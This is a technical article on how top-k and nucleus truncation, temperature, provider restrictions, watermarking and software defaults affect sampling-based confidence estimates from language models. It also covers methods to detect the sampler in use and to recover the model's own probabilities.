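With more than two possible answers, sampling can reverse the order of two questions' confidence scores. Suppose that on one question a model gives its top answer 70% and spreads the rest evenly over 30 other tokens. On another question, it gives its top answer 75% and one other answer 25%. At p = 0.9, the sampler deletes ten of the 30 weak tokens on the first question, which raises the top answer to 78%. It deletes nothing on the second, so the first question now has the higher score. Nucleus sampling at T = 1 raises a one-token answer's probability by at most a factor of 1/p, so at p = 0.9 two questions keep their order if one top answer's probability is more than 1.11 times the other's.

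Research on other decoding methods shows that a ranking can hold even when the numbers behind it change greatly. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) compared nine deterministic methods, including beam search and greedy decoding, on four tasks. They generated one output per question and computed uncertainty from token probabilities, not from repeated answers. One score was the negative logarithm of the whole output's probability. They did not test top-k or nucleus sampling, so their results can only suggest what truncation might do.

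Their measure of ranking quality, the prediction–rejection ratio, tracks the average quality of the remaining outputs as outputs are discarded, most uncertain first. It compares this with the result of an ideal ranking, which discards the worst outputs first. A ratio of 100 means the score ranks the outputs perfectly.

The table shows results for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Diverse beam search keeps several candidate texts and penalises them for being too similar.

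| Model | Average uncertainty, greedy | Average uncertainty, diverse beam | Ranking quality, greedy | Ranking quality, diverse beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 8.4 | 1,752 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 15.8 | 1,471 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| Llama3-8B-RLHF | 34.8 | 2,249 | 20.8 | −9.7 |

In the first two models, the average score grew about a hundredfold or more, but the ranking stayed about as good as before. In the third, the ranking became worse than random. Ranking quality also varied with the decoding method in other tests. For Zephyr on TriviaQA, it was 64.9 with greedy decoding, 53.3 with ordinary beam search and 23.4 with a method that penalises repeated phrases. Contrastive search, which Hashimoto and colleagues recommend, improved on greedy decoding by only 0.4 to 1 point on average across all tasks. Part of each difference may arise because changing the decoding method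 also changes the model's answers, and therefore how often they are right.

### The settings behind published scores

Several recent studies used truncated samples to measure confidence. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 four-option medical questions. They generated ten replies per question, grouped them by the option chosen and computed the entropy of the groups. After reviewing commonly suggested settings, they chose a temperature of 0.6 and a nucleus threshold of 0.9 to approximate typical use.

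Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, examined how the training that turns a language model into an assistant makes its replies more alike. This study and the others in this section used the following settings:

| Study | Replies per question | Temperature | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testoni and Calixto | 10 | 0.6 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
| Liu, main experiment | 10 | 1.0 | Nucleus, threshold not given |
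| Tomov and colleagues | 20 | Default | Default top-k and top-p |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | 1 | None | None; deterministic methods |

Tomov and colleagues used the default settings from Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models, to create realistic conditions. They call the resulting answer shares the model's "beliefs". On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of factual questions, agreement between replies was such a poor sign of a correct answer that the best correction for three of their four models was to decline every question. The samplers may cause some of this overconfidence, but measuring how much would require a set of replies drawn by full sampling.

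Testoni and Calixto repeated their experiment at a higher temperature, T = 1, and found little effect on how the models ranked in accuracy, or on the calibration and discrimination of the entropy scores. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-70B, which reasons before it answers, and whose accuracy and calibration both got worse. The calibration table might suggest a larger change, because their original settings are those in its last column, where a model probability of 80% becomes a score of 100%. They describe only the temperature as having changed, so the nucleus cut probably remained at 0.9. In that case, the comparison shows the effect of temperature, not of removing truncation.

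The scores may have been so stable because the researchers shuffled the four options before every reply, to prevent a model's preference for certain positions from affecting the results. The ten replies to a question therefore came from ten prompts with the options in varying orders. If a model picks the right option with near certainty in some orders and a wrong one in others, its replies will disagree even when truncation makes every individual choice certain. Entropy then reflects both how sensitive the model is to the order of the options and how it spreads its probability within a single prompt. Truncation can remove only the disagreement that comes from the spread within a prompt.

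The results at T = 1 also show how different ranking and calibration can be:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.868 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77% | 0.858 | 0.036 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 60% | 0.708 | 0.040 |

The smallest model's scores separated right from wrong answers as well as those of a model more than twenty times its size, but its calibration error was almost three times as large. Mixtral was nearly as well calibrated as the larger Llama, but its scores separated right from wrong answers much less well. Finding that truncation leaves one of these measures unchanged therefore does not show that it leaves the other unchanged.

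Testoni and Calixto also tried conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of options instead of one answer. It uses questions with known answers to choose how large the sets should be. They aimed for sets that contain the right option 90% of the time, and built them from 20 sampled replies per question. Llama-3.1-70B's sets contained the right option only 85.5% of the time and averaged 1.08 options, whereas DeepSeek-R1-70B's contained it 93.8% of the time and averaged 1.18. Truncation could contribute to such a shortfall, because if a set contains only options that appeared in the samples, it can't contain a right answer that the sampler has removed. The experiment did not include full sampling, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

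### A direct comparison

Liu compared several samplers on Qwen3-14B, using the first 200 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The model wrote ten replies to each question at each setting, and a program grouped replies whose pairs of adjacent characters overlapped enough. If all ten replies ended up in one group, the semantic entropy score was zero, indicating no uncertainty.

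| Setting | Questions with a single group | Average number of groups | Average semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 (baseline) | 28.5% | 3.58 | 0.832 |
| T = 1, p = 0.95 | 30.0% | 3.55 | 0.827 |
| T = 1, p = 0.9 | 33.5% | 3.40 | 0.786 |
| T = 0.7 | 30.0% | 2.96 | 0.668 |

All the measured changes are towards more agreement, as the theory predicts, but the effect of truncation is small. At p = 0.9, the average entropy fell by about 6%, and ten more questions out of 200 had a single group. This brought the single-group share to 33.5%, with a 95% interval of 27% to 40%, which includes the baseline. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduced the entropy more, by 20%, but added only three questions to the single-group total.

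The baseline may not have been full sampling. Liu gives only its temperature, 1, and the same figure of 28.5% appears in another experiment that used nucleus sampling with an unspecified threshold. If the baseline was already truncated, the table understates the full effect of truncation.

Liu concludes that the agreement comes from the model's learned probabilities, not from the sampling method. Ten replies from Qwen3-14B-Base, the version without assistant training, formed a single group on only 1% of the questions and 9.26 groups on average. Most of the agreement was clearly there before the extra cut, but the interval also allows for an increase of 11 points, which would matter to anyone who relies on the scores.

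The way replies were grouped had a far larger effect than truncation. When Liu used models that check whether two replies imply each other, the replies fell into a single group for only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions. When the program compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, this share was 71.5% at the study's usual similarity threshold. Reply length also mattered. In a test of character-based grouping on 50 questions, the share was 32% when replies were limited to 40 tokens and 8% when they were limited to 200.

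These differences help explain why truncation had so little effect. Much of the variation in the replies was in their wording. For 322 of the 790 TruthfulQA questions, Liu found that the character-based method produced several groups while the embedding method produced one. Removing unlikely tokens leaves many ways to phrase a sentence, so the number of character-based groups can remain high even if truncation removes every reply that gives a different answer. Truncation also can't increase agreement on questions where all ten replies already agree.

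The number of replies also limits what such an experiment can detect. If a model gives a one-token answer a probability of 92%, ten replies drawn by full sampling have a 43% chance of all agreeing. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 raises this to 100%. If the probability is 99%, the chance under full sampling is already 90%, so there is little room for an increase. If the probability is 70% and there is only one alternative, truncation keeps both answers and changes nothing. Only questions in a fairly narrow range of confidence will show a clear effect, and a test may contain few of them.

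Liu did not report how accurately the scores ranked answers under each sampler, or whether their calibration changed. In the main experiment, semantic entropy with character-based grouping had an AUROC of only 0.548, close to guessing, so truncation had little room to worsen the ranking. A stronger test would use short factual answers, group them by the fact they state, and draw several hundred replies per question both with and without truncation. It would also measure accuracy separately for answers with scores near 100%, where the distortion should be largest in theory.

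## Which sampling settings produced the answers?

A researcher can use truncated sampling without choosing to. The company that runs the model may fix the sampler, or the software may exclude unlikely tokens by default. Many open models also come with a settings file that adds truncation. If a methods section gives only "temperature 1", readers can't tell whether the model sampled from the full distribution or a truncated one. The defaults also change within months, so readers need the model's name, the software version and the date.

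### What the providers allow

Most researchers reach commercial models through an API, which lets their program send prompts and receive replies. OpenAI's API has long let users set the temperature and a nucleus threshold, but not k. *OpenAI Chat Completions API Reference*, an unofficial copy last checked against the original in March 2026, lists 1 as the default for both, which would amount to full sampling. It also marks temperature as unsupported on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who requested a temperature of 0.1 quotes the resulting error message, according to which the model accepts only the default of 1.

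OpenAI's newest models restrict sampling settings further. The 3 September entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as not accepting a custom temperature or top-p and not returning log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood on 25 November 2026, users must remove all three from their requests unless "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so a researcher can apparently still control the sampler on those models, but only with reasoning switched off.

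Anthropic restricted its models' sampling settings in stages. Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025) announced on 5 August that Claude Opus 4.1 would accept a temperature or a nucleus threshold (top-p) but not both, and AWS's *Request and Response* gives the same rule for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for its programming library, models released after Claude Opus 4.6 don't accept top-k and don't support setting top-p. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warned on 7 October that temperature, top-p and top-k can each cause an error on the new Claude Haiku 5.5. Some older Claude models still take custom values, but their number is shrinking. Anthropic scheduled Sonnet 4.5, for example, for retirement from its API on 30 November 2026.

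In March 2025, the documentation of Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, gave Gemini defaults of k = 40 and p = 0.95. A researcher who changed only the temperature, setting it to 1, was therefore still applying both top-k and nucleus truncation at every step. Google deprecated temperature, k and p on 21 July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a log of changes to developer documentation. In its guide to the new models, as it stood on 28 July, Google says that the API ignores these settings from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, and that later generations will return an error. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* still describes them as ignored.

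| Model and route | Custom sampler settings | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | 25 November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Temperature and top-p, with reasoning off | 25 November 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can return an error | 7 October 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter | Ignored; the request succeeds | Undated |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored | 28 July 2026 |

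The fourth row comes from the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenRouter began to treat Claude Opus 4.7 the same way.

An ignored setting can do more damage to a study than an error message, because nothing in the reply shows that the setting was ignored. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, ignores the user's value of p. If a researcher tests whether truncation matters by asking it a set of questions 1,000 times at p = 1 and 1,000 times at p = 0.9, both sets of answers will come from the same sampler and differ only by chance. The researcher could then conclude, without evidence, that truncation is harmless. Google's guide doesn't give the values that the service uses in place of the user's.

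Software between the researcher and the API can also drop a setting. Vercel changed its programming library, which connects applications to many models, to omit the nucleus threshold whenever a request to Claude also contains a temperature. The library prints a warning, but a researcher who sets p = 0.9 and misses the warning will report that threshold for answers sampled without it.

### The random draw under a watermark

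Even without truncation, a provider can change how the program picks a token. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) explains that future Claude models will leave a statistical pattern in their text to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Normally a random number determines the choice between plausible words such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it, and anyone with the key can later check whether a text fits the pattern. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

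Anthropic reports no effect on text quality, citing tests in which users and raters judged replies. Consistency-based estimation has different requirements for the sampler because it repeats one prompt many times. The words before the answer are then the same in every run, so the part of the draw that depends on them is also the same.

The simplest form of SynthID-Text draws two candidate tokens from the model's distribution and uses the key and the preceding words to give each possible token a score of 0 or 1. It outputs the candidate with the higher score and breaks ties at random. Suppose the model gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30%. If "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 0, the output is "no" only when both candidates are "no", so "yes" appears in 1 − 0.3² = 91% of runs. If the scores are reversed, "yes" appears in 0.7² = 49%. If they are equal, it appears in 70%. Averaged over the four equally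 likely combinations of scores, the frequency is exactly 70%, so the method is unbiased over many different contexts. But a researcher who repeats one prompt may get the same scores in every run, and could measure 91% or 49% however many runs she makes.

This is an inference from the published method, and nobody has shown the effect in Claude. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, interprets Anthropic's description as a random draw biased towards tokens with favourable scores, so answers would still vary somewhat between runs. Google DeepMind's paper also describes a way to switch the watermark off when the same preceding words have occurred before, which would remove the problem if it applied across separate requests. Anthropic says the watermark has no effect when only one word is right, as after "2 + 2 =", so the risk is limited to questions with more than one plausible answer.

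As of 3 December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, whose text may not reliably carry the watermark when a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. This is little help for measuring P without the watermark, because full sampling requires a temperature of 1, which is Anthropic's default.

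### Defaults in the software for open models

Researchers who run a model on their own machines can switch truncation off, but only if they know it is on. Hugging Face's Transformers library long applied top-k with k = 50 by default when sampling was on, so a version 4 user who turned on sampling and set only the temperature, to 1, still got k = 50. This default matters mainly for questions with more than 50 plausible answers.

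Truncation can also come from a file published with the model. Developers often include a file called generation_config.json with the weights, and Transformers reads its sampling settings from it. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, the file sets the temperature to 0.6, k to 20 and p to 0.95. If a script changes only the temperature, to 1, the top-k and nucleus limits still apply. Liu ran the sampler comparison on this model, so a baseline described only by its temperature could have been truncated this way.

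vLLM, a program that many laboratories use to run open models at high speed, has no truncation among its own defaults. Since 2025, however, its server has loaded the model's settings file unless the operator tells it not to, and has used that file for anything a request leaves out. A researcher who calls vLLM directly from Python and passes her own settings doesn't get the file's values. The same model at "temperature 1" can therefore be truncated through the server and untruncated in a script on the same machine.

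llama.cpp and Ollama, another program for personal computers, truncate by default. In their 2025 versions, llama.cpp combined k = 40, p = 0.95 and a min-p of 0.05 with a temperature of 0.8, and Ollama used k = 40, p = 0.9 and the same temperature. Changing the temperature to 1 leaves the cuts in place in both programs.

Developers' recommendations for their own models vary:

| Open model | Temperature | Top-k | Nucleus p |
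|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.6 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0.7 | 20 | 0.8 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | 1.0 | none given | 1.0 |

The last row describes full sampling, but a user who loads gpt-oss in version 4 of Transformers and sets only those two values still gets the library's default, k = 50.

Companies that host open models also choose defaults. EmpirioLabs, for example, offers Google's Gemma 4 26B with a default temperature of 1.0 and nucleus threshold of 0.95. A researcher who checks only the temperature would wrongly conclude that the answers were sampled from the model's full distribution.

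A request for full sampling therefore has to set temperature to 1, top-p to 1, top-k to 0 (which turns the cut off in all four programs) and min-p to 0, rather than leave the truncation settings out. It also has to go to software that applies these values.

### Before or after temperature

The order of temperature and the nucleus cut can change how often an answer appears. Studies rarely report it, but the choice of software usually fixes it:

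| Software | Order |
|---|---|
| Transformers | Temperature, then top-k, then nucleus |
| vLLM | Temperature, then top-k and nucleus |
| llama.cpp | Top-k and nucleus, then temperature |
| Ollama's own engine (2025) | Top-k, then temperature, then nucleus |
| Gemini, while Google supported the settings | Top-k, then nucleus, then temperature |

Google's documentation illustrates the order of the sampling steps with three tokens, A, B and C, which have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In Firebase's version of the example, the threshold is 0.5, so the model excludes C and then uses the temperature to choose between A and B. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, whose sample code calls Gemini 3.5 Flash, describes the same procedure.

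Two groups could report a temperature of 0.6 and p = 0.9 for the same open model and still have used different samplers, if one ran it in vLLM and the other in llama.cpp, because the two can apply temperature and nucleus truncation in different orders. At a temperature of exactly 1, the order makes no difference.

### Which probabilities the software returns

Some interfaces return log-probabilities alongside the text, and a researcher could use them instead of counting answers. These values describe the model if the software records them before applying temperature and truncation ("raw" values), and the sampler if it records them after both ("processed" values).

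vLLM can return either. An answer in its user forum, *How to get probs directly*, explains that the current engine takes log-probabilities from the model's raw output before any post-processing. The option called processed_logprobs returns the other kind. In a proposal to change this option, a contributor to vLLM explained that reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from its own scored outputs, may need the probabilities from which the program really drew. The change made the option return the final values, after temperature, top-k and top-p. This implies that in earlier versions the same option left out some of these steps, so even its name doesn't settle what a stored file of log-probabilities contains.

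The two kinds differ as follows for the question about Australia's capital, with a temperature of 1 and p = 0.9 (log-probabilities in brackets):

| Token | Raw | Processed |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.72 (−0.33) | 0.79 (−0.23) |
| Sydney | 0.19 (−1.66) | 0.21 (−1.57) |
| Melbourne | 0.06 (−2.81) | 0 (−∞) |
| Perth | 0.03 (−3.51) | 0 (−∞) |

The raw column would stay the same at any temperature and threshold. The processed column is the sampler's distribution, Q, so it has all of Q's distortions.

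A check of the method can be circular if the software returns log-probabilities that already reflect the sampling settings. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 72%, and the settings raise it to 79%. A researcher who wants to confirm that sampled frequencies reflect the model's probabilities counts "Canberra" in 79% of 10,000 runs. She then looks up its log-probability, finds −0.23, and converts that to 79%. The match confirms only that the software draws tokens as instructed.

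Someone who knows about truncation can make a different mistake and divide a processed value by the retained mass. This applies the correction twice and turns 0.79 into 0.87.

The errors grow with the length of the text. If the retained mass is 0.95 at each of 20 steps, the text's probability is 2.8 times as high when calculated from the processed values as from the raw ones. Comparing raw values from one model with processed values from another could therefore make the second model seem much more confident in the same sentences, even if the two models were identical.

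Some processed values are easy to recognise. A log-probability of minus infinity suggests that the token was deleted, since softmax gives every token some probability. If the top token's probability changes when the user changes only the temperature, that also suggests the values were processed.

### Detecting the sampler from its outputs

When the documentation doesn't describe the sampler, the answers can reveal it. The easiest test checks whether a setting has any effect. A nucleus threshold of 0.01 keeps only the most probable token whenever that token has a probability of at least 1%, so replies to a request such as "Name a random animal" should become nearly identical. If they vary as much as before, some program that handles the request isn't applying the setting. The test doesn't reveal which sampler is in use instead.

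In 2023, Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues published methods for identifying the sampler itself in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*. They tested these on open models and on commercial systems including ChatGPT. The idea is to ask for a choice whose distribution is known or nearly flat and to look for missing options. If every option were one token and equally likely, these are the numbers of different answers that could ever appear:

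| Request | Full sampling | Top-k, k = 40 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day of the week | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A month | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| A number from 1 to 100 | 100 | 40 | 90 |

Top-k keeps k options whenever a request has more than k. Under nucleus sampling, the number of options kept grows with the number available, while their combined original probability stays close to p. A thousand replies are enough to detect truncation in the last row. Under full sampling, the probability that a given number would be missing from all of them is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so even one missing number would suggest truncation, and sixty would be conclusive evidence of it.

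Real models seldom spread probability so evenly. Ansari's small models sometimes put more than 90% of the probability on one integer, so a number that never appears may just be very unlikely. The test is much stronger if the researcher can compute the model's probabilities independently, for instance by running the same open model, and add up the probabilities of all the tokens that appeared. Under nucleus sampling, this sum reaches at least p with enough samples, and the lowest sums across many prompts are close to p.

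If the model's probabilities are known, we can also test for truncation with only two possible answers. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 88% on one question and 92% on another. If "no" turns up on the first question but never in 60 runs of the second, the sampler probably has a nucleus threshold between 88% and 92%. Without truncation, all 60 runs of the second question would give "yes" less than 1% of the time (0.92⁶⁰ ≈ 0.7%).

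A low temperature can produce the same result without truncation. At T = 0.6, the 8% for "no" shrinks to about 1.7%, so "no" would be absent from all 60 runs 36% of the time. The researcher would need about 300 runs to bring that figure below 1%. If the software applies the temperature before the cut, the test measures the shifted threshold rather than the one in the settings.

Another approach is to compare two interfaces without identifying either sampler. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected replies to the same prompts from an API and from a trusted copy of the model, then tested statistically whether both sets could have come from one distribution. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test detected the typical alteration about 77% of the time. Of the 31 commercial services they tested that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11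 gave a different distribution from Meta's published weights.

A positive result doesn't identify the cause of the difference. The company may have compressed the model to save money, trained it further, added a watermark or used another sampler, all of which change the replies. A negative result is weak evidence when the effect is small. If truncation raises an answer's frequency from 88% to 92.6%, a test on that question alone needs roughly 650 replies from each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. About 90 from each are enough to detect a rise from 92% to 100% with the same probability.

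Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways to detect whether a company has secretly replaced a model. Methods that used only the text were poor at detecting subtle changes, such as compression of the model. Log-probabilities gave stronger evidence where a service provided them. GPT-6 Astra doesn't provide them, and no outsider has a trusted copy of it for comparison.

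Reasoning makes both approaches harder to interpret. A model asked for a random number may choose one during its hidden reasoning and then repeat it in its answer. Which numbers never appear would then depend on hundreds of earlier draws, each with its own kept set, so the table's counts for one-token choices would no longer apply.

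## Can the model's own probabilities be recovered from truncated samples?

Truncated samples alone don't determine the model's probabilities, however many the researcher collects. If the software also saved the retained mass Z at every step, the researcher can calculate a range that contains an answer's true probability, and this range is narrow for short answers. With access to the model, the researcher can measure the probabilities directly.

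### From the text alone

Different models can produce exactly the same truncated samples. In the table, every answer is a single token and the temperature is 1.

| Model | P(A) | P(B) | Other answers | Samples at k = 2 | Samples at p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 33% | 8% and 4% | 62.5% A, 37.5% B | 62.5% A, 37.5% B |
| Second | 62.5% | 37.5% | None | 62.5% A, 37.5% B | 62.5% A, 37.5% B |
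| Third | 6.25% | 3.75% | Thirty at 3% each | 62.5% A, 37.5% B | About 7% A, 4% B, 89% others |

With k = 2, all three models give A in 62.5% of replies, although the third model's own probability for A is only 6.25%. A million replies would estimate the 62.5% very precisely but would not show which model produced them.

Nucleus sampling with p = 0.85 does separate the third model from the others, because it keeps at least 85% of the probability. A researcher who knows p can therefore calculate limits without knowing Z. The token for A has a probability between 0.625 × 0.85 = 53.1% and 62.5%. If the deleted tokens were other wordings of A, the answer as a whole could have a probability of up to 53.1% + 15% = 68.1%.

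A researcher who can't turn off truncation can sometimes recover the original odds by raising the temperature, but only if the software applies temperature before truncation. Suppose a model gives "yes" 92% and "no" 8%, so that nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 always produces "yes". At T = 2, "yes" falls to 77% and both answers can be sampled, with odds of about 3.4 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so squaring them gives the original 11.5 to 1, or 92%. The method recovers only the odds between one-token answers, and squaring magnifies the sampling error. High temperatures also move probability to thousands of irrelevant tokens, so a small increase is better. In this example, T = 1.2 would be enough to keep "no" from being cut.

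### With the retained mass of every step

Truncation divides a surviving text's probability by Z at each step, so multiplying by the same Zs reverses the change. Each sampled text gets a weight:

w = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ

A text with sampled frequency Q makes up a share Q of the samples in the long run, and each copy contributes w. Its average contribution is Q · w, which equals its model probability, P. Adding up the contributions of all the texts that give answer A, and then of all texts, yields two estimates from N samples:

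kept probability of A = (sum of w over the samples that give A) / N

total kept probability = (sum of w over all samples) / N

The model's remaining probability belongs to texts that the sampler can't produce. At one extreme none of them gives A, and at the other they all do, so

kept probability of A ≤ P(A) ≤ kept probability of A + (1 − total kept probability)

Suppose 1,000 replies contain 625 As and 375 Bs, and Z was 0.88 every time. The kept probability of A is 625 × 0.88 / 1,000 = 0.55. The total kept probability is 0.88, which leaves 0.12 missing, so P(A) lies between 0.55 and 0.67. Similarly, P(B) lies between 0.33 and 0.45. The model must give A a higher probability than B, because A's lower limit is above B's upper limit.

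The first model in the table has this Z, and its true P(A) is at the lower limit because its two deleted tokens were answers other than A. If both had been wordings of A, the samples and recorded Zs would have been the same, but P(A) would have been 0.67.

This is importance sampling, the method that safety researchers use to estimate the rate of rare harmful replies. Many implementations divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of samples. In this example, that gives 0.55/0.88 = 62.5%, the figure the researcher started with. It estimates A's share of the texts that survive truncation rather than P(A).

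The product of the Zs is the right weight only at a temperature of 1. At other temperatures, the weight is the text's probability under the model divided by its probability under the sampler. For the question about Australia's capital, a temperature of 0.6 and p = 0.9 raise Canberra from 72% to 90% and lower Sydney from 19% to 10%, so a Canberra reply has a weight of about 0.8 and a Sydney reply about 1.9.

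The multiplication can stop at the token that determines the answer. In the example of two-word continuations of "The cat sat on", "the" is the first word of 75% of samples. If only the first word matters, the weight is the first Z, 0.4, and the estimate is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, which is the model's probability for "the". Including the second word's Z would give 0.24, because it would leave out the probability of texts that begin with "the" and continue with a deleted word. For a chatbot that says "Yes" and then explains for 200 tokens, the weight needs only the Zs up to and including the one for "Yes".

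### Why the limits fail for long answers

The gap between the limits always equals the total probability of the texts that truncation ruled out, and this probability grows with the length of the text. The table assumes that the sampler removes 2% of the probability at every step and that 60% of the samples give answer A.

| Tokens up to the answer | Total kept probability | Lower limit for P(A) | Upper limit for P(A) |
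|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 59% | 61% |
| 5 | 90% | 54% | 64% |
| 20 | 67% | 40% | 73% |
| 100 | 13% | 8% | 95% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

At 300 tokens, the samples and their Zs rule out almost no values of P(A). More samples would give more precise estimates of both limits, but the limits would stay just as far apart. The true P(A) may well be close to 60%, since the deleted texts often lead to the same answers as the remaining ones, but the samples can't confirm this.

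Khanbayov and Kurban compared 39 sampler settings, one of which deleted no tokens, in nine combinations of model and test. A sampler that used the smallest of the 39 kept sets at every step would have missed at least 99.8% of the model's probability. Such a sampler is close to always taking the top token, so ordinary settings miss less.

Long texts also make the estimates noisier. If the weights vary widely, a few texts with large weights determine the result. Statisticians describe the loss with the effective sample size:

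effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

If all weights are equal, the effective sample size is the actual number of samples. Kempton and Burrell's measurements of 100-token texts from Llama 2 7B allow a rough estimate, assuming that the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve. A hundred samples would have an effective size of about 88 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, 37 at p = 0.88, and 2 with top-k at k = 150. With k = 50, even 100,000 samples would have an effective size of only about one. Those texts began with only the word "The", and the loss should be smaller for questions on which the model is more certain.

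### With access to the model

Someone who can run the model has three ways to measure P without correcting truncated samples.

| Method | Cost | Random error | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | One generated reply per sample | √(P(1 − P)/N) | Answers much rarer than 1 in N |
| Scoring a fixed list of texts | One pass through the model per text | None | Texts that aren't on the list |
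| Summing over wordings | One pass per wording, with many more wordings for longer answers | None | Wordings nobody has found |

Full sampling needs no list of possible answers, so it can turn up answers that the researcher didn't expect. The formula in its row is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true probability. In percentage points, it comes to:

| Replies | P = 50% | P = 90% | P = 99% |
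|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Halving the random error takes four times as many replies. With ten replies per question, the number used in many studies of confidence, the random error on a single question is often larger than the shift nucleus sampling causes in the frequency of a one-token answer. Averaging over hundreds of questions reduces the random error but not the shift.

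To score a list, the researcher appends each candidate text to the prompt, reads the model's probability for each token in the candidate, and multiplies these probabilities. This is much faster than generating a reply because the model processes all the tokens of a text at once. Scoring can also measure the probability of a one-in-a-billion text, which sampling would practically never produce. The researcher has to decide whether to include the end-of-text token. Without it, the product for "Canberra" also covers longer replies that start with "Canberra". This is usually what the researcher wants for replies such as "Canberra, of course", but it also includes "Canberra is a common guess, but wrong".

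Many researchers then divide the listed probabilities by their total, which is the same as truncating to the list. If the letters A to D together have 60% of the probability and A has 30%, the rescaled score for A is 50%. The probability that the model replies "A" is still 30%, and the 50% measures only its preference for A among the four letters.

Summing over wordings starts from a longer list, which the researcher can build by collecting replies or by following the most probable tokens at each step. Like the reweighted samples, it gives a range for the probability of an answer. If the known wordings of "yes" add up to 0.61 and those of "no" to 0.27, the remaining 0.12 is unassigned, so the probability of "yes" is between 0.61 and 0.73. The researcher can keep adding wordings until the remainder is small enough, which a truncated sampler cannot do. This works well for answers of a few tokens,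 but a paragraph of reasoning has far too many possible wordings to list.

When a model reasons before it answers, it is best to combine sampling and scoring. The researcher draws the reasoning by full sampling, stops just before the answer, and reads the probability of each possible answer. Averaging these probabilities over many reasoning texts gives a less noisy estimate of P(A) than counting final answers. For example, if half of the reasoning texts lead to a 90% probability of "Canberra" and the other half to 50%, the standard error with 100 texts is 2.0 percentage points for averaging and 4.6 for counting. Counting would need about five times as many runs to be as precise.

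A researcher can estimate how far truncation moved published results by running truncated and full sampling together. Sharing random draws between the two makes the comparison more precise. Khanbayov and Kurban found that, for pairs of samplers in general, sharing draws reduced the variance of the measured difference in accuracy by a factor of 1.2 to 3.8, compared with only giving both samplers the same questions. They estimate that detecting a one-point difference takes 8 to 32 replies per question on three common tests and about 210 on the much smaller AIME 2025. At the pessimistic end of their estimate, no number of replies would be enough on AIME.

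### The same correction under grammar constraints

Programmers often need a model's output to follow strict rules, for example to be a valid database query. At each step, the usual method removes every token that would break the rules and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k and nucleus sampling use the same arithmetic, but they choose which tokens to keep based on the probabilities instead of the rules.

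*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using the example of a ban on words of more than five letters. A model writing about interest rates can get as far as "a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then has no good way to continue. Z is very small there, so multiplying by it gives the text a low weight. This corrects for the sampler having written the earlier words without regard to what would follow.

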